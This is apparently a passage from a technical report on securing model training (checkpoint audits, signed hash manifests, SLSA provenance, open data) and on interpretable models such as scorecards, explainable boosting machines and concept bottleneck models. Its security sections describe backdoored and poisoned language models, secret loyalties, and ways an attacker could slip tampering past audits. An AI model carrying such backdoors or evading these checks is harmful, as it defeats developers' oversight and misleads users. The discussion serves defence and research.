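Someone with access to the training computers could change the training program, its settings or the weights without touching the data. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and record the model's error at each one. According to Banerjee and Aarne, crude changes to the weights, such as adding random noise, are easy to spot in this record because they make the error jump.

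A stronger check is to train the model again. If the lender keeps the exact data, program, settings and random starting values, a second employee can repeat the training on another machine. For a small model, the result can be identical, so the two files have the same hash. A match shows that the recorded inputs produce this model, but not that those inputs were free of tampering.

Repeating a training run exactly is much harder for large models. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result, and thousands of processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 4, it gets 4. Such differences can build up over millions of steps, so two runs can end with different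 weights even if nobody tampered with either.

An auditor can instead start from a saved checkpoint, rerun the training up to the next one, and check whether the resulting weights match the saved ones within a small tolerance. Rerunning everything would take about as much compute as the original training, so the auditor would probably rerun a random sample of intervals. If tampering affected only one of 100 intervals, an auditor who reran five would have a 5% chance of finding it. An attacker could also escape detection by making changes small enough to fall within the tolerance.

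### Hashes and signatures for stored files

After training, the lender can protect the stored files with a manifest, which lists the hash of each one. Suppose its engineers create and sign a manifest in March. In June, an attacker changes 60 loans in the repayment file from "repaid" to "default", hoping to influence the next retraining. Before retraining starts, a program recalculates all the hashes. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

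| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| applications.csv | 7c1e…a04f | 7c1e…a04f | Match |
| repayments.csv | 9b42…d713 | 30fa…68ce | **Failed** |
| train.py | e85d…192b | e85d…192b | Match |
| model.bin | 4f06…c3a9 | 4f06…c3a9 | Match |

The program stops the retraining and alerts an engineer. The failed check shows which file changed, but not which rows changed, who changed them or why. An employee correcting an error would cause the same failure. To find the 60 loans, the engineer compares the file with a backup from March.

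If the attacker also replaced the hash of repayments.csv in the manifest, all four rows would match but the manifest's signature check would fail. To succeed, the attacker would need to sign a new manifest or disable the check.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models in this way. A large model may consist of dozens of files, and one signature on the manifest covers them all, so an attacker can't swap even one file unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints to guard against an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one.

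An attacker who steals a signing key can sign anything until someone notices. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF specification, reduces this risk. An employee logs in to prove her identity, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and signs the manifest. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log, where anyone can detect an attempt to rewrite earlier entries. An attacker who takes over an employee's login can still forge a valid signature, but it will appear in the log, which the lender can watch for signatures that its employees did not make.

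### Release and bills of materials

A signature shows who approved a file, but not how it was made. In 2020, Russian hackers compromised the process that the software company SolarWinds used to package its products. As Schneier and Ottenheimer recount, malicious code reached 18,000 customers and stayed hidden for 14 months. SolarWinds had signed the updates, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong.

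Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF specification, addresses this problem. Software producers who follow it provide build provenance, a record of which process created a program and from what inputs. SLSA's higher levels make the record harder to forge.

| SLSA build level | What the producer provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | An attacker can easily forge the record |
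| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Someone who controls the build steps may be able to reach the signing key |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the key away from the build steps | The inputs may be harmful, or an attacker may take over the service |

A model's training run corresponds to the build, and the record would include the hashes of the datasets and the training program. The lender could train its small model on a hosted service that meets level 3. Rules for ordinary software are harder to apply to a language model that trains for months on thousands of processors, with engineers stepping in to fix problems.

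A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. A model bill of materials adds the datasets, the training settings and any existing model that the developer started from. If researchers discover a backdoor in a published model, a company can search its bills of materials for systems built on that model. But the list contains only what its author declared, and a correctly listed dataset can still contain poisoned documents.

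If Souly and colleagues had released one of their backdoored 13-billion-parameter models with all of these protections, every hash would match the manifest, the signature would be valid, and the provenance record would correctly name the dataset that contained the 250 poisoned documents. The model would still produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Ordinary performance tests probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

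The signature becomes useful once someone discovers the backdoor, because users can then check whether they have the affected version. This works only for people who have the model's files. Customers who use a model on the developer's servers cannot hash it, so they need other proof of which model is running.

### What open training data makes possible

Most "open" language models come with their weights but not their training data. Users can hash and run such a model, but they cannot search its training data for the source of a suspicious behaviour. A few developers publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in 2025 with its training code and the programs for rebuilding its training data.

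This openness made several of the experiments above possible. Graf and colleagues could run planted text through the real Dolma 3 filters because the Allen Institute had published them. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching backdoor into Pythia, an older family of open models, by resuming from a checkpoint halfway through training and adding poisoned data. An outside investigator could use the same materials to check the original training, or to retrain without a suspicious group of documents and see whether the behaviour disappears.

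Attackers can study the same filters and adjust their text until it passes, and Graf and colleagues assume they will. There is also far too much data for anyone to read, so investigators have to know what to search for. Hu and colleagues point out that poisoned text can look like ordinary prose, with no rare phrase to reveal it. Open data therefore helps most after someone has noticed a model behaving strangely.

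### What frontier developers do

Little public evidence shows how far frontier companies protect their training in these ways. Banerjee and Aarne consider both data auditing and the security of training infrastructure "significantly underdeveloped". Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, sets out three levels of protection. At the lowest, a company only audits the finished model. At the next, it also reliably prevents anyone from swapping that model for another. At the highest, it keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data as well.

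The note's author suspects that frontier companies were at the lowest level in January 2026. The companies have not published the records that would confirm or refute this.

If the guess is right, these companies depend heavily on their audits. The same note suggests that conversational tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger's experiments a few months later count against this, at least for narrow loyalties. Their auditors mostly failed, while a simple screening of the training data found poisoned examples. To screen the data after a problem appears, a company must have kept a complete record of it. Forethought's author expects these records to take a long time to build, and argues that companies may need to start well before the most dangerous attacks become possible.

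## Choosing a model that people can read

The lender's data is a table with one row per past applicant and one column per fact, such as income or missed payments. Engineers call this tabular data, and several kinds of inherently interpretable model work on it. The lender has to decide which kind suits it and whether using any of them would reduce accuracy.

### Scorecards, rule lists and sparse trees

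A scorecard is a points system like the lender's current one. Criminologists were writing scorecards by hand in 1928, and programs can now build them from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one with five yes-or-no questions about a prisoner's age and earlier arrests. Each "yes" adds a point on four of the questions and subtracts one on the fifth. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of another arrest within three years of release, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

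Building a good scorecard is harder than using one. The program has to assign each input a whole number from −10 to 10, where 0 leaves the input out. With 20 inputs, there are 21^20, or about 3 × 10^26, possible cards. An engineer could instead fit an ordinary statistical model and round its weights, but Rudin warns that this tends to produce inaccurate cards. RiskSLIM, the program behind her example, searches for the best card and uses mathematical shortcuts to skip most of the candidates.

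A rule list is a chain of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits decides the case. Rudin's example predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A decision tree is similar, except that each answer can lead to a different next question. A sparse tree has few branches.

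A program can look for the best list or tree by minimizing

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules or branches).

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add one condition at a time without reconsidering earlier choices, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, which built the rule list above, found the best possible list for its Florida data in under a minute. Other datasets can take far longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable models on 216 datasets and found that those designed to stay sparse were significantly slower to train.

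Rule lists and sparse trees fit on a page, but their thresholds are crude. Suppose a rule refuses anyone whose card utilization (the share of a credit limit in use) is above 80%. An applicant at 79% and another at 81% get opposite answers, although they are practically the same.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the thresholds with graphs. With pairs of inputs included, its formula for the lender is

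ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability that the applicant will default. The left side is the log-odds of default, which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and negative when *p* is lower. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a graph of the contribution from each value of one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of inputs. The pair terms let two facts count for more or less together than they do separately.

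*InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns these graphs from data. Two later works, *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) and *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), describe the training in more detail. For the lender, it would go like this:

1. The program sorts each numerical input into bins that hold about the same number of past customers.
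2. It starts by predicting the same log-odds for everyone. If 12% of past customers defaulted, this is ln(0.12 / 0.88), or about −2.0.
3. It calculates the error for each customer. Someone who defaulted has an error of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and someone who repaid has an error of −0.12.
4. It grows a small decision tree that predicts these errors from one input, such as card utilization. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the graph for that input.
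5. It recalculates the errors and moves to the next input. After the last input it returns to the first, and it repeats this cycle many times.
6. When the single-input graphs are finished, it ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how much they would help to predict the remaining errors. It keeps the best few and trains a heat map for each.
7. It repeats the training on random samples of the customers and averages the resulting graphs. Where the graphs differ widely between samples, engineers know that the average is unreliable.

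Training is slow and can take up to ten thousand iterations, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). But the lender needs the trees only during training. Afterwards, it stores each graph as a table of values and makes a prediction by looking up a few values and adding them.

### One refusal, term by term

Suppose the lender trains an EBM and an applicant has used 80% of her credit limit, missed two payments and lived at her address for three years.

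| Term | Contribution to log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 |
| Card utilization of 80% | +0.9 |
| Two missed payments | +1.1 |
| Three years at the address | −0.1 |
| Income | −0.3 |
| Utilization together with missed payments | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **−0.2** |

Her probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or about 0.45. The lender refuses anyone above 0.30, so it declines her application. The lender can keep its old 50-point pass mark by converting the log-odds with a fixed formula, such as 50 − 20 × (log-odds + 0.85). She then scores 37, and the test for refusal letters works as before.

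The table shows the whole computation, so a loan officer can check an objection by hand. If the missed payments belong to someone else and a clean record would contribute 0, both the 1.1 and the 0.2 disappear. The total falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, so the applicant gets the card. If the error were in her address history instead, correcting it would have to lower the total by about 0.65 to change the decision.

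### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether learned models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

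The project also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

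The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They trained an additive model with a graph for each input and heat maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, which they already knew about. More impressively, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. They suspect that these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma one.

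A doctor who finds such a graph can delete or redraw it without changing the others. At the lender, editing a graph would create a new version of the model, which two employees would have to sign. Whether an edit is right depends on how the model will be used. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, including intensive care for patients with asthma.

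The additive model lost little or no accuracy. The table gives AUCs for pneumonia and for a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees, and each tree can use many inputs, so nobody can read the combined result.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
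| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include a neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks beat logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, so the additive model with pairs recovered most of that advantage.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

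Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

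An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives a similar warning about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs.

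Rudin also thinks opaque models make human error more likely. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

The first step of this argument proves less than it seems to. A statement about one decision can be true without reproducing the whole model, and a refusal letter can pass the lender's rerun test even if the model is opaque. Rudin considers such counterfactual explanations insufficient, partly because they cannot account for facts outside the database, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. Her case therefore depends heavily on the further claim that lenders and courts would gain little accuracy from opaque models.

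Rudin's technical reason to expect this is that many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a theory that may be wrong, and she warns that the readable model may be hard to find. She also limits her strongest claims about accuracy to data with meaningful columns, like the lender's.

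Some of Rudin's evidence comes from a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that readable models performed as well as explained black boxes on FICO's data. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complex models are not always more accurate, but it maintains that there is a trade-off between performance and readability when better performance requires complexity.

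### Accuracy in recent benchmarks

Recent comparisons with boosted trees mostly support Rudin. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting quantities, and 7th of 32 at both yes-or-no predictions and choosing between several categories. They describe it as performing comparably to leading boosted-tree programs such as LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* also cites a 2023 test in which EBMs performed about as well as XGBoost.

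However, the model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested is harder to read than most additive models because it includes every pair of inputs. With the 46 pneumonia inputs, a reader would face 1,035 heat maps instead of 10. The model's high rank is only indirect evidence of how a model with a few pairs would rank.

The same study tested how well the models perform when new cases differ from old ones, as they will if the lender starts to attract younger applicants. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a region out of each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The additive model's performance fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of that, and the median was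 0.12. The result is encouraging for the lender but far from conclusive, because they compared their own model with only one other, and only on predicting quantities.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, gives Rudin less support. It tested 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The four best were two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two boosted-tree programs (LightGBM and CatBoost), none of them readable. The top three ranked that high because of a final step that combines many differently tuned copies of the same model.

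Opaque models have since improved further, especially through tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model on many tables, usually artificial ones. The lender would then give it past applications with their outcomes, and the model would predict the outcome of a new application without further training. Erickson and colleagues found that these models already performed best on small datasets, with up to about 10,000 training rows.

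TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as chess does for players. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,676 for its foundation model and 1,626 for a rival, TabPFN-3. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports 1,904 for another foundation model, 94 points behind the leader, LimiX-2. The developers chose what to report, but they took these ratings from the shared leaderboard.

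A rating of 1,676 implies that TabAbax should beat a random forest with default settings on about 98% of datasets. But Elo ignores the size of each win, so a model that always wins narrowly gets the same rating as one that always wins by a wide margin. The lender therefore cannot work out from these ratings how many defaults a better model would prevent. The lender's data is also unlike most of TabArena's. It has 200,000 rows, while only two of TabArena's 51 datasets have more than 100,000. TabArena also leaves out data that changes over time, and the lender has to predict next year's defaults from past years.

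Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore looks weaker than it did in 2018, at least for small datasets. The lender could still lose almost no accuracy by choosing a model that people can read.

A foundation model would also make the lender's decisions harder to rerun. Each prediction depends on the table of past applications that the lender gave the model, so the lender would have to keep that exact table as well as the model. Some researchers want to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the graphs of an additive model in a single step.

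### Where readability breaks down

Correlated inputs make explanations ambiguous even in a small additive model. Suppose that applicants with higher incomes almost always pay higher rents, and that the two inputs together lower the log-odds of default by 0.6. The model would predict equally well if income contributed −0.6 and rent 0, if each contributed −0.3, or if income contributed −0.9 and rent +0.3. In the last version, the lender would tell an applicant that her high rent counted against her. Each explanation is faithful to its own version of the model, but the three give her different reasons.

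EBMs train on one input at a time in very small steps, which *InterpretML* presents as a way to reduce this problem. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) considers the remedy effective. Training this way probably divides the effect more evenly between income and rent, but it cannot show which division matches the real world. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an EBM's explanations may not make sense to an expert, even if the model is transparent. The lender can retrain on different samples of its data, see which graphs keep changing, and either drop income or rent or report them as a group.

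Large models have too many terms to read. Caruana and colleagues' model for returns to hospital had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They sorted the terms for each patient, and they say that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one person. That helps a doctor with one patient, but an auditor looking for another asthma pattern would still have thousands of graphs to read. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design", but they accept that nobody can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, so a readable design also needs a limit on its size.

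Raw images and text are even harder, because a single pixel has no meaning that a graph could show. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training photographs. The final decision is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the computation. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on, though harder to train. But a reader still has to judge what two similar parts have in common.

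Companies may also have little reason to offer readable models. Rudin found that the three-rule list described earlier predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on the Florida data. The company that sells COMPAS can charge for it because it isn't a set of three rules that anyone could copy for free. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this problem.

Another argument for secrecy is that people would otherwise game the system. An applicant who knew the utilization graph could pay off her card the day before applying and run up the debt again a week later. Rudin answers that a system people can game is probably badly designed. The lender could instead use average utilization over the past year, which an applicant can lower only by owing less for months.

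### Measuring the gap

The lender can find out how much predictive performance, if any, it would lose with a readable model by fitting both readable and opaque models to its own data. Before anyone sees a result, the lender's managers should write down how large an advantage would justify an opaque model. The engineers then train every model on older applications and test it on the most recent year, using the same inputs and equal tuning effort. They should try several readable models, because Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions. The opaque candidates should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model.

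If an opaque model is more accurate, the engineers should look at the applicants on whom the models disagree, since the readable model may lack a useful input or a term that combines two inputs. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the results and correcting the data.

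Suppose a default costs the lender €2,000, and producing and testing explanations for an opaque model would cost an extra €300,000 a year. The opaque model would have to prevent 150 defaults a year to pay for itself. The managers require it to prevent 300, because the €300,000 doesn't include the harm to some refused applicants who would get wrong reasons.

In the test year, the best readable model is an EBM and the best opaque one uses boosted trees. Both approve the same number of people, but each approves 2,000 whom the other refuses. In these two groups, 600 of the people approved by the EBM defaulted, compared with 530 of those approved by the opaque model. Using the opaque model would therefore have led to 70 fewer defaults, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 126. Even the top of that range is below the lender's threshold of 150, so the lender chooses the EBM.

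The lender knows the outcome only for people it approved, so the test leaves out everyone it refused. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses in return for a fairer comparison.

The lender would have good reason to choose the opaque model if the lower end of the interval were above 300 and the engineers had failed to close the gap. Its refusal letters would still have to pass the quarterly test. Other decisions need different thresholds. The pneumonia researchers gave up 0.09 of AUC on one dataset because an unseen pattern could have killed patients. A hospital that reads scans might choose the opaque model if the readable one missed many more tumours.

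Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The lender can meet the second requirement without waiting for a law by keeping both models' results, the test data and a record of the standard its managers set.

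## Making a neural network decide through named concepts

The additive models that suit the lender's table don't work on raw images such as X-rays. A concept bottleneck model instead uses a neural network to turn the image into values for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur". A much smaller model then calculates the output from those values alone, which makes them a bottleneck.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to detect severe arthritis of the knee. It has two concepts, a narrowed joint space and bone spurs, and rates each from 0 to 1. For one patient, the network gives 0.9 for the narrowed joint space and 0.2 for bone spurs. The final step multiplies these values by weights of 2 and 3, then subtracts 2:

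2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 − 2 = 0.4

Read as log-odds, 0.4 means a 60% probability of severe arthritis. A doctor looks at the X-ray and sees a clear bone spur. She changes the second value to 0.9, and the model recalculates:

2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 2.5

The probability rises to 92%. The doctor has corrected the network's reading without any retraining, and she can see exactly how much the correction changed the probability.

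Her correction shows how the model works but doesn't show what causes arthritis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis. Correcting a "swelling" value could improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### Training and correcting the model

Koh and colleagues turned ordinary image networks into concept bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one number per concept. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer, but the trained model needs only the image.

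They tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For knees, the error in the table is the typical distance between the model's grade and the radiologists' grade on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, it is the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Training | How the final part learns | Knee error | Bird error |
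|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | From the finished network's predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Together with the network | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimizes

(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

A large λ keeps the concepts close to their labels, and a small one lets the network bend them to improve the answer.

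Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on knees but reduced it by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Koh and colleagues used image networks designed in the mid-2010s. They also found that, on knees, a sequentially trained bottleneck model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. When they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds that no longer matched the species, the ordinary network got 63% wrong and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong.

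The researchers imitated a doctor's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best because its final part had learned from true labels. But a joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse after correction, because its concept values had moved so far from their labels that its final part made worse predictions from the true values.

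Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues made the final step of the knee models more readable by replacing its small three-layer network with a weighted sum like the hospital's. They could not explain why. No doctors took part in these tests, and the simulated corrections in the bird tests assumed that experts never misidentify a feature.

Labelling ten features on thousands of X-rays is expensive. Prototype networks, such as the bird identifier that Rudin describes, avoid this cost by tying each output to parts of training images. A doctor using one would see that part of the joint resembles part of a training X-ray. She could reject a bad comparison, but the network would have no "bone spur" value for her to correct.

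### Leakage

Leakage happens because a concept's value, a number between 0 and 1, can encode information other than the concept. Suppose many severe cases come from one hospital, whose X-rays have a mark in the corner. During joint training, the network could learn to raise the bone-spur value from 0.7 to 0.9 whenever the mark is there, because this improves its prediction of severity. A doctor would read 0.9 as strong evidence of a spur, although part of that value reflects which hospital took the X-ray.

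High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows a model that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse.

One way to measure leakage is with mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have severe arthritis, so each patient's diagnosis has one bit of uncertainty. If the true bone-spur label agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of the patients in each half, it provides 0.278 bits. If the network's bone-spur value, rounded to yes or no, agrees for 95%, it provides 0.714 bits. The extra 0.436 bits cannot come from the concept as doctors define it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based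 Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and distinguishes it from inter-concept leakage, in which one concept's value carries information about the others that the true labels lack.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied similar measures to four designs, training each one once. Task leakage was 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one), and 0.108 for a design that treats concepts as probabilities. The fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts need not carry extra information. A low leakage score therefore means little unless changing the concepts also changes the answer.

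The scores also depend on how researchers estimate the information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the leakage. The measure tracked the leakage, but its stability depended on which program they used to estimate the information.

Leakage arises when the final part works with values between 0 and 1, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). Rounding each value to 0 or 1 can reduce it, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. For the hospital's patient, 0.9 and 0.2 would become 1 and 0, and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0. Rounding doesn't remove all the hidden information, since the rounded bone-spur value in the earlier example still carried 0.436 extra bits. It also removes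 uncertainty, because a possible spur at 0.45 now looks the same as no spur.

Independent training also helps, because a final part trained only on true labels cannot learn a hidden code. It may reduce accuracy, though. On birds, Koh and colleagues' independent model had an error rate about four percentage points higher than the joint one. Some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage, but they did not measure this.

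### Adding a side channel

If the list of concepts leaves out something important, developers can add a side channel, which carries information from the image to the answer without passing through the concepts. This often restores accuracy but makes corrections unreliable. Suppose a scratch on an X-ray looks like a bone spur. The network gives the bone-spur concept a value of 0.9, which adds 2.7 to the score, and the side channel adds another 1.5. A doctor spots the scratch and sets the bone-spur value to 0, which removes the 2.7. But some of the 1.5 may also come from the scratch, and she has no way to find or remove that part.

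Koh and colleagues also trained networks that predicted the concepts and the answer side by side. This was their most accurate design on birds, with an error rate of 16.2%, but editing the predicted concepts doesn't change the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on them.

Barbiero and colleagues explain what a side channel breaks. Their Standard Interpretable Model is a theory of what makes a model readable for a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It sets three conditions:

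- The model and the person agree on what each concept means.
- Fixing the concepts fixes the output, so nothing outside them can change it.
- The model combines the concepts in ways the person can follow.

Under the theory, a model and a person agree on a concept if their values for it change in the same way when the object changes. If someone enlarges an apple in a picture, the model's value for "size" should rise, as a person's would. Adding a hospital's mark to an X-ray should not change the model's value for "bone spur".

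Developers can pursue each condition by penalizing violations during training, which encourages the condition without guaranteeing it, or by building the model so that violations are impossible. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. A much larger language model combines the two approaches and includes a side channel.

### How Steerling-8B works

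Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters that sends its predictions through named concepts. The company followed it with a technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling reported below, but not the benchmark scores of rival models. The company has released the base model's weights, so outsiders can check many of its measurements.

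Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by restoring masked tokens in text. In Guide Labs' benchmarks, it writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about until no masks are left. It can use tokens on both sides of a position within the block, and tokens from earlier blocks but not later ones. Madsen and colleagues call this causal diffusion. They chose it because many concepts span a whole phrase, and because the mask gives the model a learned way to represent a missing word.

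Most of the model is an ordinary transformer, the standard network design for language. For each token, it produces a long list of numbers, *h*, which a standard model would pass straight to its output layer. Steerling first splits *h* into

*h* = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The 33,732 known concepts have names, while the roughly 100,000 that the model discovers for itself start without them. Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. In the finished model, the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones contribute to each token, and the residual is whatever those concepts don't account for.

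The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for any token splits exactly into these contributions. Suppose the word "serve" gets a score of 4.5, made up of 1.2 from "tennis", 0.6 from "sports coaching", 2.1 from discovered concepts and 0.6 from the residual. Without "tennis", the score would be 3.3.

This exactness proves less than it seems to. The residual is defined as what remains, so the parts would add up just as exactly if every concept were nonsense. Madsen and colleagues accept that a dominant residual would make the sum exact but "practically vacuous". Whether the concepts do any useful work depends on the training, which minimizes four errors together:

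- **Language error.** The model restores the wrong tokens.
- **Concept error.** The known concepts disagree with the labels on the text.
- **Reconstruction error.** The discovered concepts fail to capture what the labelled concepts leave over.
- **Independence error.** The known and discovered concepts carry overlapping information.

The labels indicate that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. The model therefore combines its predictions for the masked tokens. If "tennis" has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.

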